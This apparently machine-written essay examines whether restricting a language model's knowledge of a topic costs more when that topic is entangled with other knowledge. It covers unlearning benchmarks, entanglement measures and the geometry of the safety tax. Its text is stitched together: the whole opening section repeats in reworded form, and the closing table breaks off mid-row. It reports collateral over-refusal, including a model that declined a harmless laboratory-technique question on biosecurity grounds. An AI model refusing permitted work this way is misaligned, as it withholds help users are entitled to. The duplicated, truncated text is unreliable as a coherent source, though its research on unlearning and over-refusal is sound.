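# Does restricting a language model cost more when the restricted topic is entangled with other knowledge?

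## What is being restricted, what can it cost, and what does "entangled" mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a vast body of books, articles and web pages, from which it also learns things its developers would rather it didn't know, such as private facts about people, copyrighted passages and methods for making weapons. Here, a *restriction* is any measure a developer uses to try to stop a model from knowing, discussing or helping with a chosen topic, the *target topic*. Restrictions can also damage abilities and answers that developers didn't mean to change. It is an open question whether this damage is larger when the target topic is *entangled* with other knowledge than when it stands alone. The question matters in practice because the topics that worry developers most tend to be closely connected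 to ordinary science.

A fictional author is about as isolated a topic as a developer could ask a model to forget. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built this task in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 imaginary authors, trained other models on the result, and then asked for 2, 10 or 20 of the authors to be removed. Nothing else in the training text mentions these people, so the experimenters know exactly where the knowledge came from. The task is meant to resemble forgetting a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. The isolation is not perfect, because imaginary authors have birthplaces, parents and genres as real ones do.

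Suppose a developer wants a model to forget dangerous virology but still help a medical student. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts biological knowledge by hazard, from harmless textbook facts about the cell to a recipe for smallpox. Expert-level virology falls in between, including reverse genetics, the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. This middle group is the difficult one to restrict. For example, the paper counts the engineering of viral vectors as hazardous, but these vectors also deliver the genes in gene therapy, which the student will have to learn about. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions on biological risk, defines "close-to-boundary" knowledge as general or widely known information about risky subjects, which a model should always give. It describes the threshold itself as a gradient rather than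 a solid line.

### Four kinds of restriction

Developers have four main ways to restrict a topic, and each acts on something different. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers all four.

*Data filtering* removes text before training. The developer uses keyword lists or classifiers (models that sort texts into categories) to flag text in the training data, then deletes it. The model is never trained on the deleted text, so filtering changes its knowledge.

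*Unlearning* also aims to remove knowledge, but it does so by training a finished model further, which takes far less compute than training a new one. Some methods lower the probability of the right answers. RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, scrambles the model's internal activity on target texts and keeps it fixed on others.

In *refusal training*, the developer shows the model examples of declined requests or rewards it for declining. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) calls this "gating", as opposed to "erasure".

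*Filters* are separate classifiers that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what they classify as dangerous. They restrict access without changing the model's knowledge or behaviour. A block and a refusal can look much alike to a user, but an evaluator can often tell them apart. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tracks the refusals of public models over time in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). It treats blocks at the developer's interface as a sign of the surrounding system, and refusals in the model's own words as a sign of the model.

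Developers usually combine several of these measures, and the way they release the model limits which ones they can choose. If anyone can download the model, users can often remove the filters and, with little effort, undo any training done after pretraining. For this reason, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) identifies data filtering as one of the more promising safeguards for such releases.

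### What a restriction can cost

If a restriction is meant to stop a model from explaining how to build a virus, losing that ability does not count as a cost. To measure other effects, researchers use a *forget set* of texts on the target topic and a *retain set* of texts or tasks on which the model should stay as good as before. An *adjacent topic* is a permitted topic close to the target, and the retain set may or may not include it.

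*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) divides the English Wikipedia into three sets. All biology articles form the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences form the adjacent set, and the remaining articles, from history and culture to the less related sciences, form the retain set. The unlearning runs train on retain texts to protect them, but never on adjacent ones. Medicine is therefore unprotected, much as a neighbouring subject would be if a developer forgot to list it.

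*Near cost* is the ability a model loses on adjacent topics, as when the medical student gets a worse explanation of how a vaccine works. *Far cost* is the ability it loses on unrelated topics, such as algebra. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measures the intended loss, near cost and far cost separately by testing each model on the forget set, on other passages from the same subject, and on passages from different subjects. Maini and colleagues divide distance more finely, testing the model on the imaginary authors it should keep, then on real authors, then on general facts about the world.

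A *collateral refusal* is a refusal of a harmless request, caused by a restriction aimed at something else. Many researchers call this "over-refusal". The model can still have the ability to answer, but it, or a filter around it, withholds the answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined, on biosecurity grounds, a request about a laboratory technique that breaks open the human cells in a patient's sample and destroys their DNA, so that the DNA of any microbes stands out. An evaluator who marks such a refusal as a wrong answer will mistake it for ignorance and look for gaps in the model's knowledge instead of the cause of the refusal.

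Much of this research uses two multiple-choice tests, WMDP and MMLU. WMDP, from Li and colleagues, has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions leave out truly sensitive material and cover its precursors, neighbours and components instead, so a WMDP score is only a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. MMLU is older and covers 57 academic subjects, and researchers use it to check what a model has kept. *ICCU* (2026) uses TOFU and WMDP as its unlearning tasks and MMLU as its reference for general ability. A model that guesses scores about 25% on either WMDP or MMLU.

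An overall MMLU score mostly measures far cost. If each subject carried equal weight, a 30-point drop in virology alone would lower the average by about half a point. Near cost shows up only in the separate subject scores, so Li and colleagues look at college biology and virology separately.

### Four levels of entanglement

People who agree that virology is entangled with medicine may mean different things by "entangled." A target topic can share at least four things with what a developer wants to keep.

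In the simplest sense, topics are entangled when they share texts and words. Training data on biological sequences and pathogens helps a model with vaccine development, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and could also help somebody modify a pathogen. A single article may be useful for both purposes. A filter that deletes whole documents must either remove the useful paragraphs along with the dangerous ones or keep both.

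Facts can also imply one another. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of a developer who wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts both can deduce the third, using a rule that ignores stepchildren. Wu and colleagues say that a method *deeply* unlearns a fact only if nobody can deduce it, by a given set of logical rules, from what the model retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adopts the same requirement.

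Under this definition, any method must lose some permitted knowledge. To hide Wyatt's parentage, the developer must also remove the marriage or the paternity, either of which may be harmless in itself. Wu and colleagues call a set of removals *minimal* if no smaller part of it would hide the target, and one target can have several such sets. They score a method on how much of a minimal set it removed (recall) and how much of everything outside that set survived (accuracy). Removing the necessary permitted fact therefore counts as part of the task, and only losses beyond it count against the method.

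The third kind of sharing is inside the model. As a model reads a passage, it produces a long list of numbers at each stage. Each list is a *representation* of the passage, and passages that the model handles in similar ways have similar representations. How the model processes a passage depends on its *parameters*, the millions or billions of internal settings that training adjusts. The *gradient* for an example measures how much the model's error on it would change if each parameter moved slightly. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, moves them in the direction that raises the error on the forget set.

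Changing parameters to unlearn one passage can also affect other passages that run through them. Suppose a toy model represents each passage by two numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A virology passage is (1, 0), a medical one is (0.8, 0.6) and an algebra problem is (0, 1). An unlearning step on the virology passage changes only the first weight. If the step lowers the model's output on that passage by 1, the output on the medical passage falls by 0.8 and the output on the algebra problem doesn't change. The medical output falls because the medical passage's representation points in a similar direction to the virology passage's. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026), a study of image classifiers, analyses simple linear models of roughly this sort. Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement at this internal level, as the degree to which two domains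 share structure in the network, whether representations, processing pathways or parameters.

Finally, a model may respond in the same way to two requests that have no knowledge in common. A model that has learned to decline questions about killing may also decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes two tests for this habit, XSTest and OR-Bench, both made up of harmless prompts whose words or themes usually appear in harmful ones. Marshall and colleagues vary tone, length and framing in their own test so that a model cannot do well merely by declining whenever a word like "weaponization" appears.

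Some of this overlap is *intrinsic*, meaning that it comes from the subject matter and every model that learns the subject will have it, as with the Ross family. Other overlap is *incidental*. A model of limited size may store virology and algebra in some of the same parameters only because it has too few to keep them separate.

### Why costs need a common strength

Any restriction does little damage to a model's other abilities if it is weak enough, so comparing the damage from restricting two topics is not very informative unless both topics have been suppressed equally. The invented numbers below show a model's scores, in percent, on a target topic and on a retain set as a developer strengthens one unlearning method.

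| Setting | Topic A: target | Topic A: retain | Topic B: target | Topic B: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Light | 50 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Medium | 30 | 57 | 50 | 58 |
| Heavy | 26 | 52 | 30 | 52 |

At the medium setting, the model has forgotten much less of Topic B than of Topic A, so their retain-set losses of 2 and 3 points aren't directly comparable. When the target score has fallen to 50, the retain score has dropped 1 point for A and 2 for B. When the target score has fallen to 30, the retain score has dropped 3 points for A and 8 for B. Plotting each pair of columns as a line gives a *retain–forget trade-off* curve, and the fair comparison is between the heights of two curves at the same amount of forgetting.

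Wybitul and colleagues make their comparisons this way, at a fixed rise in the model's error on the forget set. They also stop a run once that error slightly exceeds the error of a model that never saw the biology articles, because they consider that going further damages the model without removing more biology. The last step for Topic A in the table looks like that kind of damage, since the model loses 5 points of retained ability for 4 points of forgetting, with the target score already close to guessing.

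Su and colleagues instead use a ratio based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. They divide the logarithm of perplexity's growth factor on another set of passages by the logarithm of its growth factor on the forget set. If perplexity rises fourfold on the forget set and twofold on the other passages, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 0 means the method was selective, 1 means it damaged both sets equally, and above 1 means it damaged the other passages more. The ratio makes many runs easy to compare, but it can mislead when the two logarithms don't grow in proportion, because the same topic then gets a different ratio at each strength of restriction.

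BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from general users and 144 that it should answer. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the 398. Collateral refusals on two topics are therefore comparable only when the model refuses a similar share of the dangerous requests on each.

### Two hypotheses about the cost

One hypothesis is that the cost of a restriction rises with entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues reason that if the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep share a lot of structure, it should be harder to remove one without harming the other. A developer who applied the same method at the same strength to an imaginary author and to virology should then see a higher cost for virology, mostly in the form of near cost. Better technique would reduce the total, but the part that comes from intrinsic overlap would remain.

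The rival hypothesis is that the damage depends on the training method and data rather than the topic. It comes mainly from research on the *safety tax*, or *alignment tax*, which is the ability a model loses as a side effect of safety training. Developers often train a model to imitate examples of safe answers written by people or another model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, conjecture that the gap between those examples and what the model would itself have written causes the loss of reasoning ability. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this conjecture to training on any fixed set of finished answers, even ones the model wrote, instead of correcting the model on answers as it produces them. If this is right, restricting virology is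 not inherently more damaging. Careful training on it might do little harm, while careless training on even the most isolated topic could ruin a model's mathematics.

Both could be true at once, and I think the most plausible mechanism on offer combines them.

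## What is being restricted, what can it cost, and what does "entangled" mean?

A large language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. It learns to do this from a vast body of books, articles and web pages, and it also absorbs material its developers would rather it lacked, including private facts about people, copyrighted passages and methods for making weapons. A *restriction* is any measure a developer uses to try to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen topic, the *target topic*, or to stop the model from discussing or helping with it. Restrictions can also damage abilities and answers that nobody wanted to change. The question is whether that damage is larger when the target topic is *entangled* with other knowledge than when it stands alone. This matters in practice because some of the topics that worry developers most are closely tied to ordinary science.

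Knowledge about an author who never existed is largely isolated from other knowledge. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 imaginary authors, trained other models on the result, and then asked for the removal of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Nothing else in the training text mentions these people, so the experimenters know exactly where the knowledge came from. The real-life counterpart they have in mind is a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. The isolation is about as complete as it can be, though imaginary authors still have birthplaces, parents and genres, as real ones do.

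Suppose the developer wants the model to forget dangerous virology but still help a medical student. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts biological knowledge by hazard, from harmless textbook facts about the cell to a recipe for smallpox. Expert-level virology falls in between, including reverse genetics, the reconstruction of a virus from its genetic sequence. This middle band is hard to restrict without losing useful knowledge. The benchmark classes the engineering of viral vectors as hazardous, for example, but these vectors also deliver the genes in gene therapy, which the student must learn about. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a set of test questions on biological risk, use "close-to-boundary" for general or widely known information about risky subjects, which they think a model should always give. They describe danger as rising gradually,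 with no sharp line between safe and hazardous knowledge.

### Four kinds of restriction

Developers have four main ways to restrict a topic, and each acts on something different. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers all four.

*Data filtering* happens before training. The developer uses keyword lists or classifiers (models that sort texts into categories) to flag material in the training text, then deletes it. Filtering changes the model's knowledge because the model is not trained on the deleted material.

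*Unlearning* also targets knowledge, but after the model has been trained. The developer trains the finished model further so that it loses the chosen material, which takes far less compute than training a new model. Some methods lower the probability of the right answers. RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, scrambles the model's internal activity on target texts and holds that activity fixed on others.

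In *refusal training*, the developer shows the model examples of declined requests or rewards it for declining. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) calls this "gating", as opposed to "erasure".

*Filters* sit outside the model. A separate classifier checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. The model's knowledge and behaviour stay the same, but users' access to them is restricted. A block and a refusal can look alike to a user, but an evaluator can often tell them apart. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), in which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tracks public models' refusals over time, treats a block at the developer's interface as a sign that the surrounding system stopped the answer, and a refusal in the model's own words as a sign that the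 model did.

Developers usually combine several of these measures, and how they release a model limits their options. If anyone can download the model, users can often remove the filters and undo later training with little compute. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore identifies data filtering as one of the more promising safeguards for such releases.

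### What a restriction can cost

If a restriction is meant to stop a model from explaining how to build a virus, losing that ability does not count as a cost. To measure other effects, researchers use a *forget set*, which contains texts on the target topic, and a *retain set*, which contains texts or tasks on which the model should perform as well as before. An *adjacent topic* is a permitted topic close to the target, and the retain set may or may not include it.

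In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) divide the English Wikipedia into three sets. Biology articles are the forget set, articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences are the adjacent set, and the rest, from history and culture to less related sciences, are the retain set. During unlearning, they train the model on retain articles to protect that knowledge, but never on adjacent ones. Knowledge of medicine is therefore unprotected, much as it would be if a developer forgot to include a neighbouring subject among those to protect.

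*Near cost* is the ability a model loses on adjacent topics, as when the medical student gets a worse explanation of how a vaccine works. *Far cost* is the ability it loses on unrelated topics, such as algebra. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measures the two separately, along with the intended loss, by testing each model on the forget set, on other passages from the same subject, and on passages from different subjects. Maini and colleagues test increasingly distant knowledge: the imaginary authors the model should still know about, real authors, and general facts about the world.

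A *collateral refusal*, which many researchers call an "over-refusal", is a refusal of a harmless request that results from a restriction on something else. The model may still be able to answer, but it or a filter around it withholds the answer. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined a request about a laboratory technique on biosecurity grounds. The technique breaks open the human cells in a patient's sample and destroys their DNA, so that the DNA of any microbes is easier to detect. An evaluator who marks such a refusal as a wrong answer will mistake it for a lack of knowledge.

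Two multiple-choice tests recur throughout this research. WMDP, from Li and colleagues, has 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. It leaves out sensitive material and asks instead about precursors, neighbours and components of that material, so a WMDP score is an indirect measure of weapons-related knowledge. MMLU is an older test of 57 academic subjects, and researchers use it to check what a model has kept. *ICCU* (2026), for instance, uses TOFU and WMDP as its unlearning tasks and MMLU as its reference for general ability. On both WMDP and MMLU, a model that guesses gets about 25%.

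An overall MMLU score mostly measures far cost. If each subject carried equal weight, a model could lose 30 points in virology alone and its average would fall by about half a point. Near cost shows up only in the scores for individual subjects, so Li and colleagues look at college biology and virology on their own.

### Four levels of entanglement

People who agree that virology is entangled with medicine may mean different things by "entangled". A target topic can share at least four things with what a developer wants the model to keep.

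In the simplest kind of entanglement, two topics share texts and words. Training data on biological sequences and pathogens helps a model with vaccine development, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and could also help somebody modify a pathogen. A single article may contain both useful and dangerous paragraphs, and a filter that deletes whole documents has to remove both or leave both.

Facts can also imply one another. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of a developer who wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child (the rule ignores stepchildren). Wu and colleagues therefore say that a method *deeply* unlearns a fact only if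 nobody can deduce it from what the model retains, using a given set of logical rules. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses the same requirement.

Under that definition, to hide Wyatt's parentage the developer must also remove the marriage or the paternity, either of which may be harmless in itself. Wu and colleagues call a set of removals *minimal* if no smaller part of it would hide the target, and one target can have several such sets. They score a method on how much of a minimal set it removed (recall) and how much of everything outside that set survived (accuracy). No method can avoid removing the extra permitted fact, and the scoring treats that removal as part of the task and counts only losses beyond it against the method.

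The third kind of sharing is inside the model. As a model reads a passage, it turns it into long lists of numbers in successive stages. Each list is a *representation* of the passage, and passages that the model handles in similar ways have similar representations. What the model does with them depends on its *parameters*, the millions or billions of internal settings that training adjusts. For any one example, the *gradient* records how much the model's error on that example would change if each parameter moved slightly. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error, while gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, moves them in the direction that raises the error on the forget set.

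Unlearning one passage can affect others because they use the same parameters. Suppose a toy model represents each passage by two numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Let a virology passage be (1, 0), a medical one (0.8, 0.6) and an algebra problem (0, 1). An unlearning step on the virology passage changes only the first weight. If the step lowers the model's output on that passage by 1, the output on the medical passage falls by 0.8 and the output on the algebra problem stays the same. The medical passage is affected because its representation points in a similar direction to the virology passage's. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, a study of image classifiers, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse simple linear models of roughly this sort. Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement at this internal level, as the degree to which two domains share structure in the network,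 whether representations, processing pathways or parameters.

Finally, a model may respond the same way to two requests that have no knowledge in common. A model that has learned to decline questions about killing may also decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes two tests for this, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless prompts that look harmful. Marshall and colleagues vary the tone, length and framing of prompts in their own test so that a model cannot do well merely by declining whenever a word like "weaponization" appears.

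Some of this overlap is *intrinsic*, meaning that it comes from the subject matter and every model that learns the subject will have it, as with the Ross family. Other overlap is *incidental*, meaning that it comes from the model's limited size. Virology may share some parameters with algebra, for example, only because the model lacks room to store them separately.

### Why costs need a common strength

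Any restriction does little harm to a model's other abilities if it is weak enough, so a comparison between two topics means little unless the restriction is equally effective on both. The invented numbers below show a model's scores, in percent, on a target topic and on a retain set as a developer strengthens one unlearning method.

| Setting | Topic A: target | Topic A: retain | Topic B: target | Topic B: retain |
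|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Light | 50 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| Medium | 30 | 57 | 50 | 58 |
| Heavy | 26 | 52 | 30 | 52 |

Each topic's pair of columns traces a *retain–forget trade-off* curve, and the fair comparison is between the heights of the two curves at the same amount of forgetting. When the target score has fallen to 50, the model has lost 1 point on the retain set for Topic A and 2 for Topic B. When the target score has fallen to 30, it has lost 3 points for A and 8 for B. Comparing the topics at the medium setting would be misleading, because the loss there is 3 points for A and only 2 for B, but the model has forgotten much less of B.

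Wybitul and colleagues also make their comparisons at a fixed rise in the model's error on the forget set. They stop a run once that error is slightly higher than the error of a model that never saw the biology articles, because they consider any further rise to be damage that removes no more biology. The last step for Topic A in the table looks like this kind of damage, since the model loses 5 points of retained ability for 4 points of forgetting, with the target score already close to guessing.

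Su and colleagues use a ratio instead. They measure how many times perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, multiplies on the forget set and on another set of passages, then divide the logarithm of the second factor by the logarithm of the first. If perplexity rises fourfold on the forget set and twofold on the other passages, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 0 means the method was selective, a ratio of 1 means it damaged both sets equally, and a ratio above 1 means it damaged the other passages more than the forget set. The ratio makes many runs easy to compare, but it can mislead where the curve bends, because the same topic then gets a different ratio at each strength.

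BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for general users and 144 that it should answer. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the 398. Collateral refusals on two topics are therefore comparable only when the model refuses a similar share of the dangerous requests on each.

### Two hypotheses about the cost

One hypothesis is that the cost rises with entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues reason that it should be harder to remove knowledge without harming the knowledge a developer wants to keep when the two share a lot of structure. If a developer applied the same method at the same strength to an imaginary author and to virology, the cost should then be higher for virology, and most of it should be near cost. Better technique would reduce the cost, but not the part that comes from intrinsic overlap.

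The rival hypothesis is that how much ability a model loses depends on the training method and data rather than on the topic. It comes mainly from research on the *safety tax*, or *alignment tax*, which is the ability a model loses as a side effect of training to make it safe. Developers often take examples of safe answers from another model or from human writers and train their own model to imitate them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, conjecture that models lose reasoning ability because these examples differ from what the model would itself have written. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this suspicion to training on any fixed set of finished answers, even ones the model wrote, instead of correcting the model on answers as it produces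 them. If the hypothesis is right, careful training to restrict virology might do little harm, while careless training on even the most isolated topic could severely damage a model's mathematical ability.

Both explanations could be true at once, as Dolgova and Stich describe. Some unlearning methods push the deleted examples towards arbitrary answers that a model retrained without those examples would not give. Shared representations then spread this error to neighbouring knowledge. Dolgova and Stich attribute whatever the retrained model has lost to the missing data, and any further loss to the method. Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so experimenters often need another way to separate the two explanations. They can vary the overlap while holding the method and data fixed, or keep the topic and vary the method. According to Wybitul and colleagues, earlier work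 on entanglement kept the model fixed and varied the data or the algorithm, which mixes the effect of overlap with the effects of everything else that changed.

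## How is entanglement measured, and why might it raise the cost?

Experimenters need to measure the overlap between two topics in order to vary it or hold it fixed. Researchers have proposed several measures, some computed from the texts alone and others from the representations inside a trained model. These can rank the same pairs of topics differently, so the choice of measure matters.

### The Entanglement Score

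Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, compare the scatter within the forget and retain sets with the distance between them. They built their *Entanglement Score* for image classifiers, but the formula needs only representations, so it would work for a language model too. Before unlearning starts, they run every example through the model and record its representation at the last stage before the model picks an answer. The score is then

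ES = (V_R + V_F) / (½(m_R − m)² + ½(m_F − m)²)

m_R is the mean of the retain set, and V_R is its variance, the average squared distance of its examples from that mean. m_F and V_F are the same quantities for the forget set, and m is the mean of all the examples.

Real representations are long lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the retain examples sit at 0 and 2 and the forget examples at 8 and 10. Each set has a variance of 1, the means are 1 and 9, and the overall mean is 5. The top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is 16, so the score is 0.125. If the retain examples instead sit at 0 and 10 and the forget examples at 4 and 8, the variances are 25 and 4, the means are 5 and 6, and the overall mean is 5.5. The top is then 29 and the bottom is 0.25, so the score is 116.

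Scores on real images are higher still. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the least entangled split scored about 310 and the most entangled about 1,610. Even the least entangled split of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, scored about 960 in a larger network. A score is therefore useful for comparing splits of the same data in the same model, but means little by itself.

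The formula also reduces each set to a mean and a spread, so it can give a high score to sets that are easy to separate. If the retain examples are at 4 and 6 and the forget examples are at 0 and 10, both means are 5, so the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Yet checking whether a number is between 3 and 7 separates the two sets perfectly.

### Shared words, names and directions

Counting shared words is easier and requires no model. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a language model reads text. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) measures the share of a retain text's n-grams that also occur in a forget text, averaged over many pairs of texts. If the forget text is "the virus leaves the cell" and the retain text is "the virus enters the cell", four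 of the retain text's five words match, an overlap of 80%. Only two of its four pairs of consecutive words match, "the virus" and "the cell", an overlap of 50%.

WMDP comes with forget and retain sets for biology and cybersecurity, and Dang and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each. The biology sets overlapped by 20.8% for single tokens and 5.5% for token pairs, and the cybersecurity sets overlapped by 27.5% and 12.3%.

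Dang and colleagues calculated these overlap figures to explain why their variant of RMU failed with WMDP's own retain sets. With Wikipedia text as the retain set, the method had cut one model's WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 23.7%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 55.0%. With WMDP's retain sets, they tried the method at each of 29 layers of the model. At most layers it removed almost nothing, and at the two layers where the biology score fell below 30%, the MMLU score also fell to about 30%. Word overlap is a plausible reason for the difference, but they give no overlap figure for the Wikipedia text to compare with. They also kept the settings from the Wikipedia runs, and better settings might have done less damage.

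N-grams miss meaning. Two papers can report the same fact in different words, and two unrelated papers will share plenty of words like "the".

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, count names instead. They draw a graph of the target topic, linking two people, places, objects or events if the source text mentions them together. Their graph of the seven Harry Potter books has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, with the main characters as anchors. To score a prompt, they count how often it mentions each entity, multiply that count by 0.85 for every link between the entity and the nearest anchor, and add the results. If a prompt mentions Harry once, a character one link away from him once, and an object two links away twice, its score is 1 + 0.85 + 2 × 0.7225, or about 3.3. A developer can calculate this score before running any unlearning.

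The score depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. Shah and colleagues raise the score by replacing a pronoun with a character's name, without changing the question. The graph also covers only the target topic. A fact can be central to Harry Potter and unrelated to anything the developer wants to keep, so a high score is evidence of ties within the forget set, but only indirect evidence of near or far cost.

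A common measure of entanglement in trained models is the *cosine similarity* between two concept directions. A *concept direction* is the direction in which a model's representation of a text moves as the text becomes more about the concept. One simple way to find the direction for virology is to subtract the average representation of ordinary texts from the average representation of virology texts. The cosine of the angle between two concept directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the toy model of the previous section, virology at (1, 0) and medicine at (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. The measure relies on the assumption that a single direction captures a whole concept, and its value can change with the layer and the sample of texts.

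All four measures handle one-way dependence badly. Physics depends on mathematics far more than the reverse, so a model that lost its mathematics would fail at mechanics problems, while a model that lost its physics could still factorise polynomials. But the Entanglement Score and the cosine are the same whichever subject is the forget set, and the links in Shah and colleagues' graph have no direction. N-gram overlap can change when the two sets swap places, but the change comes from the length and vocabulary of the texts. The logical rules that Wu and colleagues use for deep unlearning do run one way, from premises to a conclusion, but writing them by hand is feasible for a family tree and much harder for virology.

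### How an update on one text changes another

None of these numbers is itself a cost. To see why overlap might cause damage, it helps to follow a single unlearning step.

Take a virology passage that a developer wants the model to forget. Its gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and gradient ascent adds a small multiple of that list to the parameters. A medical passage has a gradient of its own. If one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and multiplies the total by the size of the step, the result is roughly the rise in the model's error on the medical passage:

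change in medical error ≈ step size × (medical gradient · virology gradient)

Only parameters that matter to both passages contribute to the sum. The step harms the medical passage where the two entries have the same sign and helps it where the signs differ. This approximation holds for small steps, but a long unlearning run changes the gradients and can eventually damage passages that initially had nothing in common with the target.

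Small overlaps can also add up across a forget set. Suppose each of 100 virology passages shifts the error on an algebra problem by 0.05. If the shifts go up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 0.5 in either direction. If they all go up, the total is 5. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why gradient ascent had the largest effect on the most connected facts in their experiments. The parameters behind such a fact also support many other facts in the forget set, so training disturbs them repeatedly.

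Zhao and colleagues suspect that when a method trains a model on wrong answers, those answers carry over to retain examples with similar representations, as Dolgova and Stich describe.

A developer can try to prevent such damage by training on medical texts at the same time, but the toy model shows that this may move the damage to another topic. Lowering the first weight by 1 to forget virology also lowers the medical output by 0.8. Raising the second weight by 1.33 restores the medical output. But the algebra output depends only on the second weight, so it is now wrong by 1.33, even though algebra shares nothing with virology.

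If the developer protects algebra too, neither weight can change, and the developer cannot remove virology at all. In this model, the virology output always equals 1.25 times the medical output minus 0.75 times the algebra output, so preserving the medical and algebra outputs also preserves the virology output. Similarly, Wyatt's parentage can be deduced from Camila's marriage and Xavier's paternity.

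A third weight would help if only virology passages used it, because the developer could then change that weight alone. The cost of a restriction may therefore depend on how many weights the model has as well as on the topic.

### A geometry of the trade-off

In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) builds a mathematical theory of safety training in general from a similar picture. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions in a model's representations. Moving a representation along the *safety direction*, v, makes the model safer, while a *capability direction*, c, is the one that improves a skill such as arithmetic fastest.

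Safety training shifts the representations by some amount δ. Developers usually penalise the model for straying too far from its original behaviour, and Young treats this penalty as a budget, B, that limits the length of the shift. The safety gain ΔS is the part of the shift that lies along v, and the capability change ΔC is the part that lies along c. If α is the angle between v and c, the largest safety gain available for a given capability change is

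ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

This curve is the *trade-off frontier*. The formula adds two contributions to safety. The part of the shift along c has length ΔC and adds ΔC cos α. By Pythagoras's theorem, this leaves √(B² − ΔC²) of the budget, which is best used at right angles to c, where it cannot affect the capability and each unit adds sin α to safety.

A developer who refuses to lose or gain any capability sets ΔC to zero and still gets a safety gain of B sin α. Young defines the *tax rate*, τ, as the squared length of the part of v that lies within the capability directions. For a single capability, τ is cos² α, so the gain available at no capability cost is

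B√(1 − τ)

Suppose the angle is 95°. Using the whole budget in the safety direction gives a safety gain of B and lowers capability by 0.087B. Keeping capability fixed still gives a gain of 0.996B, so the developer can avoid the entire loss by giving up 0.4% of the safety gain. At 120°, getting the full gain lowers capability by 0.5B, and keeping capability fixed reduces the gain to 0.866B. A developer who accepts a capability loss of 0.1B at this angle can get a safety gain of 0.912B.

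| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate τ | Safety gain at no capability cost | Capability change at full safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.866B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
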